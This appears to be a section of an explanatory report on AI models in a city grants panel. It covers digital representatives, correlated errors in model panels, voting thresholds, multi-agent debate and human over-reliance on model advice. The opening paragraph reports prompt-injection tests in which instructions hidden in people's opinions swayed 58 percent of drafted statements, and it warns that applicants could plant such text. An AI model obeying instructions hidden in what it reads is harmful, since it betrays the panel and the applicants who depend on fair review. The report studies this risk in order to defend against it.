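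Gudiño-Rosero argues that people should have final approval and also control how their representative is built, which data it uses and what happens to its output. Outsiders may also try to influence the representative. In Gudiño-Rosero's tests on a small model that drafts group statements, instructions hidden in people's opinions changed the stance of 58 percent of the statements. Several defences together cut this to 20 percent. A representative on the city panel would read text written by applicants, who have an obvious reason to hide instructions in it.

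None of these checks works if the member no longer understands the decisions. People who trust a digital twin to vote as they would may stop trying to understand what they are voting on, a risk Gudiño-Rosero calls political deskilling. If they do, their approval becomes a formality, and the twin keeps using their old opinions because they haven't formed new ones.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues see the same danger but point out that most small investors don't vote now. A representative could give them some influence, and an explanation of an unexpected vote might get them interested. Panel members have more to lose, because the city appointed them to read applications and argue about them. The panel could allow a representative for an occasional absence and replace a member who keeps needing one.

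## Combining the votes of several models

A digital representative predicts one member's vote, whereas a panel of models produces its own verdict. A supplier might offer the city panel five models that each vote on whether an application is eligible. Eligibility has a correct answer, so the value of using five models depends on how much more often they will be right than one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

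The usual argument for a panel is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns yes-or-no questions with a correct answer, and it assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters make their mistakes independently. If the voters are also equally accurate, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

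Suppose five independent voters are each right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048.
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096.
- All five are right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277.

The total is 0.942, so the majority is right 94.2 percent of the time. With nine voters, the figure is 98 percent.

Both conditions matter. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Independence means that a voter is no more or less likely to make a mistake on a case when another voter has made it. Models trained on much the same text are unlikely to meet this condition. The earlier calculation for five digital representatives also assumed independent errors, which is doubtful if all five run on the same model.

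### What shared errors do

Suppose one application in ten contains something that misleads every model, such as an unusual budget form. On the other nine, the models err independently and each is right eight times in nine, so each model's overall accuracy is still 80 percent. A majority of five is right on 98.8 percent of the ordinary applications and none of the misleading ones, which makes 89 percent overall, and adding more models could not raise this above 90 percent.

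*Odds Law* (2026) generalizes this result. Adding models to a panel does not correct its majority vote on cases where a shared influence makes each model more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences make cases harder but still leave each model more likely to be right than wrong on every case, a large enough panel finds the answer.

The effective number of votes expresses this overlap as a number of independent voters. To calculate it, list each model's results on the same cases, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then calculate the correlation between each pair of lists and take the mean. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys gives

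effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

where k is the number of models. The formula compares how much the panel's average error varies from case to case with how much it would vary if the models were independent. With a correlation of 0, five models count as five votes. With a correlation of 1, they count as one. For any correlation in between, the result can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however many models join.

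In the example with the misleading applications, the correlation is 0.44 and the effective number of votes for the five models is 1.8. But their majority is right 89 percent of the time, almost as often as a majority of three independent voters with the same individual accuracy (89.6 percent). The effective number of votes measures overlap and can't be used to work out a panel's accuracy.

### Nine models, two votes

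*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The first five models supplied 90 percent of that. Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions and simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the models had erred independently.

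| Task | Best single model | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel barely matched its best member on the first task and did worse than that member on the others. A group can pick the best member only if it has cases with known answers, but it also needs them to judge the panel. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped. The best of the stable methods closed 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, on a single task.

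On the first task, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1 percent of the items where the models disagreed. Human reviewers could start with the cases where the models disagree, but about one unanimous verdict in eleven would still be wrong.

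Some of these mistakes are open to dispute, because the sentences were often ambiguous and a model counted as wrong whenever it differed from most people. But Kohli found that the models were only slightly more independent on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, with 2.67 effective votes. On the chatbot answers, which had fixed correct labels, the models had 1.99 effective votes.

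People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from the same human labels, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people, since their own labels determined which answers counted as correct. Still, it suggests that a human reader may add more to a panel of models than another model would.

### Several runs of one model

The easiest way to form a panel is to ask one model the same question several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes by models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Repeated runs were no more useful when Qi and colleagues used language models to predict Americans' votes.

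Changing the instructions may not make the votes more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes giving one model a different problem-solving strategy for each vote in a mathematics competition, and concludes that this doesn't work. In Kohli's experiment, asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier who promises "five independent assessments" how many different models produce them.

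### Whether stronger models err more alike

Different models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

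Some wrong answers are simply more tempting than others, so random picking is a low bar. Accurate models also agree often just because they are usually right. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form

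(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

The pattern also appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Each model picked the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.41 independent votes. The errors of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.20 on the same pairs, but these models averaged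 66 percent accuracy.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions, three perfect models will all appear to fail on the same 3. Such mistakes matter more for models that make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key barely changed their estimate, but they ran that check on the small models, which had many real errors. For a different task, numerical estimation, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error on each question by only 5.3 percent. In that task, thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, so a panel that asks models how many people a project will reach may gain little from adding more models.

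A test on Colombian law shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate on questions closer to a committee's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote count couldn't show which one. The models ranged from 58 to 90 percent in accuracy, so equal votes also let the weaker ones outvote the stronger.

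A panel sometimes does better than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and instructions were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of them. The city panel therefore has to compare the majority vote with the best single model on the kind of case it handles.

### The limit for an endless panel

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports votes by 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on whether to approve or reject 1,557 items. The items came from four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing computer code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes.

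Li and Hai describe each vote as the result of a hidden score, with the model approving when the score falls on one side of a cutoff. The score is

√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × e

where W is the same for every model on a given case and e is particular to one model. Both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and for models from different open-weight families it averaged about 0.58.

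The Kish formula uses the correlation between models' errors, with each answer scored as right or wrong, rather than this latent correlation. For two models that are each right 80 percent of the time, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.35, close to what Kohli found.

In a very large panel, the individual parts cancel out and the shared part remains. If every model is right with probability p, the majority's error approaches

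Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842. Dividing by √0.58 = 0.762 gives 1.105, and Φ(−1.105) is 0.1346. Even an unlimited number of models would therefore cut the error only from 20 percent to about 13 percent. Five models would reduce it to about 16 percent, whereas five independent voters would reduce it to 5.8 percent.

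The limit varies with the pair of models. Li and Hai measured correlations between models from different open-weight families, and across the middle 90 percent of those correlations, the limit ranges from about 4 to 18 percent. A supplier could improve accuracy far more by finding models with a low correlation than by adding models with an average one.

### How many approvals to require

Instead of using a simple majority, the panel could accept an application if any one model approves it, or only if all five do. A lower threshold lets through more ineligible applications, and a higher one rejects more eligible ones.

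The best threshold depends on how common each kind of case is and how much each mistake costs. Li and Hai combine these in one ratio:

κ = (share of bad cases × cost of accepting one) / (share of good cases × cost of rejecting one)

The loss to minimise is the share of good cases rejected plus κ times the share of bad cases accepted. As κ increases, the number of approvals to require for the lowest loss stays the same or rises.

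Suppose 160 of the city's 200 applications are eligible and 40 aren't. Five models judge them, with a latent correlation of 0.58. Each model is right 80 percent of the time on both eligible and ineligible applications. The last two columns measure loss, counting each eligible application wrongly rejected as 1.

| Approvals required | Eligible but rejected | Ineligible but accepted | Total cost if accepting an ineligible one is twice as bad | Total cost if it is ten times as bad |
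|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5.3 | 18.3 | 42 | 188 |
| 2 of 5 | 13.4 | 10.7 | **35** | 121 |
| 3 of 5 | 25.2 | 6.3 | 38 | 88 |
| 4 of 5 | 42.9 | 3.4 | 50 | **76** |
| 5 of 5 | 73.2 | 1.3 | 76 | 87 |

If accepting an ineligible application is twice as bad, κ is 0.5 and the panel should require two approvals. If it is ten times as bad, κ is 2.5 and the panel should require four. If a member checks every accepted application before the city pays, a wrongly accepted one wastes little more than that member's time, so two approvals, or even one, may be enough.

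Shared errors weaken the strictest rule, unanimous approval, the most. If the models' errors were independent, all five would approve an ineligible application 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵). With a latent correlation of 0.58, they do so 3.3 percent of the time, about a hundred times as often.

Li and Hai tested this approach by estimating accuracy and correlations on half the items and applying the chosen thresholds to the other half. The average loss, where lower is better, was 60.25 with a simple majority. It fell to 52.50 when they set the threshold from the costs and treated the models as independent, and to 50.77 when they also accounted for shared errors. The total reduction was 15.7 percent, and about 82 percent of it came from setting the threshold from the costs.

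This suits a small committee, which can estimate costs in a discussion but would need many past cases to estimate correlations. The gain depends on the costs, though. Li and Hai averaged over five values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and a committee for which simple majority is already the right threshold would gain nothing by changing it. With panels made of three runs of one model, the reduction was only 2 percent.

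### When nine approvals mean less than eight

More approvals usually mean stronger evidence that a case is good. Li and Hai show that this can fail when the models' errors overlap more on bad cases than on good ones.

If nine models each independently approve a good application 75 percent of the time, all nine approve it 7.5 percent of the time, and exactly eight do so 22.5 percent of the time. Most bad applications get few approvals, but one in ten is a polished fake that each model has a 95 percent chance of approving. Across all bad applications, nine approvals occur 6.3 percent of the time and eight occur 3.0 percent of the time. Eight approvals are therefore about 7.5 times as likely for a good application as for a bad one, while nine are only 1.2 times as likely, because the fakes often get all nine approvals and good applications usually miss at least one.

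This reversal is probably uncommon. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlations were almost the same for good cases (0.58) and bad ones (0.60), although some pairs of models overlapped more on the bad ones. A grants panel has more reason to worry than most, because applicants can tailor their wording to the models that will read it, and wording that misleads one model may mislead the rest. The panel can check for the reversal by comparing how often nine-vote and eight-vote approvals turned out wrong. It should still read unanimous cases, especially as members may find agreement among several models more convincing than one model's advice.

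### From past cases to a verdict

To measure the errors that the models share, the city needs past applications whose eligibility someone has established from the rules, without using the models. All the candidate models should judge the same cases separately, because discussion before the vote could spread one model's error to the others. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 cases. Accurate models need more cases because they make few errors to compare. Even with 400 cases, Hossain and colleagues could only narrow the correlation between their three strongest models to between 0.42 and 0.68. The city should record wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because they have different consequences and the models may share one kind more than the other.

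**Panel members should differ.** Different brand names aren't enough, as the three companies' models showed. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two votes. They then replaced at most two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate models. This raised a measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but duplicated other members' errors, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy.

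The gain in accuracy was small, and diversity can reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined the five small models with six stronger ones, the panel was worth 3.83 votes and was right 91.5 percent of the time. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was worth only 1.41 votes but was right 93.3 percent of the time. On a second task, where the strong models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent right against 68 percent. The city should add a weaker model only if it improves the panel's decisions on past cases.

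Members should set the threshold before the round opens. They agree on how bad each kind of mistake is and estimate what share of applications will be ineligible. They then count the mistakes each possible threshold would have made on half of the past cases, and use those judgements to choose the threshold with the least expected harm. They test it on the other half against simple majority and the best single model. If the panel of models doesn't beat the best model, the city can use that model alone and spend the savings on a human second reader. Members should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes a model, because the old correlations may no longer hold.

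Reports of a vote by several models should give the error rate rather than rely on the number of models. If ten models compare two systems on 100 cases, they produce 1,000 votes but still only 100 cases. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference between two sets of answers in 79 percent of such comparisons, while a test that counted cases found one in only 52 percent. "Five out of five models approved" is just as misleading in the minutes of a grants meeting. A more useful entry would read: "All five models approved. In our last 200 test cases, they approved 90 unanimously, and 6 of those were ineligible."

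## Letting models argue before they decide

The models in a panel can also read each other's answers before they vote, which researchers call multi-agent debate. One model may then catch another's mistake, but a mistake can also spread from one model to the rest.

### How a debate runs

1. Each model answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. A program sends each model the others' answers and asks for an updated answer.
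3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. A majority vote on the last answers settles the question. In some systems, a judge model reads the exchange and decides instead.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, testing it on copies of the model then behind ChatGPT. In one problem, two copies had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and the other gave the correct total, 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy mixed the two methods and got 560. It accepted 595 only in the following round.

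Three copies of a model that debated for two rounds got 81.8 percent of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69 percent for a majority vote without debate. On school mathematics, the figures were 85 and 81 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. The debating copies also wrote more answers than the voting ones, which may explain some of the gain. Du and colleagues noticed that the models were "agreeable", and that telling them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

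### Debate or vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The researchers took one vote on the first answers and another after the debate. The table shows the average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

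| Model | One copy alone | Vote on first answers | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

All of the improvement here came from voting, and some of it was lost when the models then debated. For Qwen, the loss after two rounds came entirely from arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99 percent in the vote before debate to 76 percent in the vote after it. On the other six benchmarks together, the two votes were about equally accurate, though the later vote was slightly more accurate on a few, such as medicine. Results were worst when a central model merged the answers in each round, with averages below those of one copy working alone.

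Choi and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, on two benchmarks, and it did about equally well with voting and debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews other research and also reports that copies of one model often do no better by debating than by voting when both methods are given the same amount of computing.

### Why a round can leave the odds unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain this result by modelling debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In their account, a model's chance of giving the right answer stays the same on average during a debate.

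Suppose each of three models has a bag with three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". Each model answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60 percent of the time. It then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its bag for each one.

| Right answers among the first three | How often this happens | Each model's chance of being right next time |
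|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 of 8, or 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 of 8, or 37.5% |

Averaged over the four rows, the chance is still 60 percent. A lucky first round makes the models more accurate and an unlucky one makes them less so, and the two effects cancel out. The majority vote's accuracy falls slightly, from 64.8 to 64.2 percent, because all three models have now added the same balls and are more likely to be wrong together.

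The argument makes the strong assumption that the models start with the same beliefs, or at least that each model's belief matches the average of those whose answers it reads. It also assumes that models give every answer equal weight, however good or bad the argument for it. If models can recognise a good argument, debate can raise the chance of a correct answer. To show how much this could matter, Choi and colleagues ran an artificial version in which any model that found the right answer kept it. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71 to 83 percent, but this method is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer. Telling models to keep an answer that matched the majority's brought accuracy only to about 75 percent, still below the plain vote.

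### Who convinced whom

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison that earlier experiments lacked. Three copies of a model either debated or reflected privately. In private reflection, each copy reconsidered its own answer for as many rounds as the debate lasted, without seeing the others' answers. Both conditions allow time to reconsider, so any difference in results must come from reading other answers. The researchers tested three small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

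After three rounds of debate, Qwen and Gemma were each 1.2 percentage points more accurate than in their first vote. Llama gained 0.5 points, which could be chance. But all three copies of a model agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

Longer debates left the copies with almost no independent judgement. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, 94 to 99 percent of the groups were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36 percent after private reflection. The three debating copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, while the three reflecting copies were worth 1.70 to 2.10. In the shorter debates, groups that went from a 2–1 split to unanimity settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. A unanimous verdict after a debate may therefore be little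 more than a repeat of the original majority's answer.

The researchers also made models answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. For Qwen, 65 percent of the answers that changed in debate had already changed at that point, compared with 22 percent in private reflection. Much of the explanation Qwen wrote in debate therefore came after it had already made its choice. The arguments in the messages still mattered, because they moved Qwen's answers about twice as much as the bare answers did.

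### Whether stronger models resist a majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of three or four models logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The teams discussed one character at a time. A model that began in a correct majority almost always stayed right. When a model began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini 30 percent. In one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6 percent of the time.

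Stronger models resisted the mistake more often, but they still went along with it about two-thirds of the time. These corrections were rare, but they raised a team's final score more than any other kind of change.

Newer models may have the opposite problem on questions of preference and rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling debate 50 political and social questions. In every arrangement, more than 90 percent of final choices were the same as the first. Instructions about tone affected what the models wrote much more than what they chose. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10 to 19 percent when told to be hostile.

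If the city had models debate whether to fund the orchestra or the kitchen, the transcript could be lively even though no model was ever likely to change its choice.

### People and models as judges

In another form of debate, two models defend opposite answers and a separate judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. By design, about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

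| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are too large to explain by chance. People learned from hearing both sides, but their accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer, whether right or wrong.

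But the paper's title overstates the contrast. Most of the models already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve, whereas people's final accuracy was not far above chance. On these questions, a committee would have done better to ask GPT-5.2 than to judge the debate itself. When models were instructed to hold true or false beliefs, to imitate the human judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points. This is an imperfect comparison with a mistaken person, because a model told to hold a false belief may be following its instructions when it refuses to change its answer.

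Carro and colleagues also had several judges discuss their verdicts after the debate. Discussion didn't improve accuracy for human judges, whose most accurate method was a vote weighted by each judge's confidence. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. When the copies didn't have to agree, a judge who was the only one with the right answer abandoned it 26 percent of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it just 18 percent of the time.

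### When debate helps

A debate can improve on the first vote by recovering a correct answer that was outvoted or by finding one that no model had given. It can also overturn a correct verdict. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, express the gain from debate as the first two effects minus the third.

Suppose the city's models vote on 100 eligibility cases and get 75 right. In 13 of the other 25, at least one model had the right answer. If a debate corrects 5 of those 13 and 1 of the remaining 12, but makes 4 of the 75 right answers wrong, the score rises to 77. If it corrects 3 of the 13 and none of the 12, but makes 6 right answers wrong, the score falls to 72. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so when their vote is wrong, a debate among them has few right answers to recover.

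Zhao and colleagues treat the martingale as a limiting case that does not apply to some models. Debate produced a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B but not for Qwen2.5-3B. With the same amount of computation, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 percent accuracy with debate and 71.6 percent with a vote over 20 answers. But most of that gain came from a set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30 to 50 percent. Across the other seven subjects, the average gain was 0.8 points. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains that Hu and colleagues, using a separate theory, also prove that debate can outperform the vote under certain conditions.

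In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, models can test each proposed solution against the characters' statements. The teams' accuracy rose from 17 percent before debate to 69 percent after it on puzzles with four characters, and from 3 to 36 percent on those with eight. These are by far the largest gains here, but they may not all come from debate, because the study had no private-reflection group. Going through a puzzle one character at a time might also have helped a model working alone, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 broke ties.

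**Different models.** In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent when the seven judges came from a mix of five models, but it didn't help seven copies of one model. In the mixed groups, judges in the minority were also more likely to give way when they were wrong than when they were right. Mixing models can't make up for a lack of ability, though. In the logic puzzles, teams of weak models did poorly whatever the format.

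**Different information.** If each model has only part of the evidence, a vote without discussion can't combine it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with hidden profile tasks like those used to study human groups. In one task, four models choose where a town should evacuate to. All four are told that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One is also told that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam is about to release water. The other two get the facts that rule out the tunnel to East Town. The models have to combine what they were told to work out that people should drive to North Hill.

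On three such tasks, discussion raised accuracy from 1 to 23 percent for GPT-4.1 models and from 13 to 39 percent for human groups. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of models reached 30.1 percent after discussion, while a single model with all the facts reached 80.7 percent. Requiring the models to use a set structure for communicating helped considerably. But if the city can give every model the whole application, it should do that first.

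### Failures between agents

The evacuation groups failed mainly because the models didn't request information that only other members had. They settled on the information they all shared and stopped looking for more. Larger groups did worse. Training may not fix this. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that a judge model found withheld information in 18.5 percent of conversations before training and 18.7 percent after, although the trained models ignored each other's input less often.

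Errors also pass from one model to the next when models divide up the work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory and a fourth books the trucks. These three agents do their own jobs correctly, but none of them checks the chart. The same could happen on a grants panel if one model extracts the budget figures and the others see only its summary.

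In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 debates in which open-weight models reached a wrong answer. The models failed to correct mistakes in 95 percent of them, which is to be expected in debates that ended wrong. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent, but the models agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates and 20 percent of the successful ones. They also kept to a mistaken reading of the question in 60 percent of the failed debates, compared with 8 percent of the successful ones. Many failures began in the second round, when the models first saw each other's answers.

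Letting models look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Going from three models to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. A city that can afford only one of the two should give its models better access to source documents rather than add more models.

### What to keep for inspection

Suppose an applicant must have been registered for at least 12 months. Three models debate one application, and the supplier's report says "eligible, 3–0". The full record might look like this:

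| Stage | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Ineligible: the certificate is 11 months old | Eligible: the form says "over a year" | Eligible: the form says "over a year" |
| After reading the others | Eligible: "the other reviewers confirm the date" | No change | No change |
| Final vote | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

A member who sees the first row will open the certificate. The city should therefore require the supplier to save each model's first answer before any model reads another's.

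It should also save each change of mind, with the reason the model gave and the messages it had just read. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) required models to declare in every round whether they had changed position and why. The stated reason may not be the real one, since many of Qwen's answers changed before it wrote any reasoning. But a member can still check whether the reason cites a fact from the application. Model A's reason cites only the other models, so its change of mind is not evidence that the group is eligible.

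The record should also include any dissent that remains at the end. In a study by He and colleagues, three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions, and 686 debates ended in a 2–1 split. The minority was right in 25.5 percent of those. When GPT-4o was asked to read the debates and overrule the majority if needed, it corrected 70 wrong verdicts but changed 94 correct ones to wrong. A small statistical program did better, correcting 39 and getting 9 wrong that had been right. It relied mainly on how much support each side's arguments had received during the debate, along with signs such as models switching sides without a substantive reason. But it learned from debates with known answers, and a city may not have many of those. The panel could instead send every split verdict to a member, along with the minority's argument and the relevant page of the application.

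The city can also use the saved first answers to test whether the debate is worth running. On past cases with known answers, it can count the first answers as votes and check whether the verdict after the debate is more accurate than the result of that vote. If it isn't clearly more accurate, the models can stop after their first answers.

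## Keeping members from leaning on the models

However the models reach their verdict, the members still have to decide whether to accept it. They can err by accepting a model's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

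### Telling over-reliance from agreement

A member who gives the same answer as the model may have reached it alone, so researchers record the member's first judgement, then the advice, then the final judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where the first judgement and the advice differ into four outcomes. It also points out that cases where the two agree cannot be used to measure reliance, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

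Suppose a member of the city panel judges whether 100 applications are eligible, and the model is right on 80 of them.

| Advice | Member's first judgement | Cases | Kept first answer | Changed to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | – |
| Right | Wrong | 22 | 10 (under-reliance) | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 7 | 5 (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | – |

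The member was right on 70 cases before seeing the advice and on 77 afterwards. The over-reliance rate is 5 out of 12, or 42 percent, and the under-reliance rate is 10 out of 22, or 45 percent.

Many experiments use a looser measure and count how often the final answer matches wrong advice. Here that is 13 out of 20, or 65 percent. But the member would have made 8 of those 13 mistakes, and so scored 40 percent, without any advice. A comparison group that gets no advice can correct for this. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, included such a group, which gave the AI's wrong answers significantly less often than people who had seen the suggestions.

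Over-reliance can show up in only 12 of the 100 cases, so its rate is hard to estimate. With 5 changes in 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 15 and 72 percent. A panel can get a better estimate by practising on past applications with known answers and including plenty of wrong advice.

For scores and sums of money, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final score − first score) / (advice − first score)

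If a member gives the orchestra 4, the model gives it 8 and the member then settles on 6, the weight on the model's advice is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 among pathology experts who revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. They moved towards the advice whether it made their estimate better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure.

On a question of preference, such as whether the orchestra deserves a 4 or an 8, the weight measures influence but not error. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe another difficulty with chatbots in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A chatbot's influence can build up over a long exchange and affect how a person frames the question, so there may be no single moment when the person accepts or rejects advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also tracking whether people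 check what they are told. The city could record whether a member opened the application after reading the model's view of it.

### Whether a group protects its members

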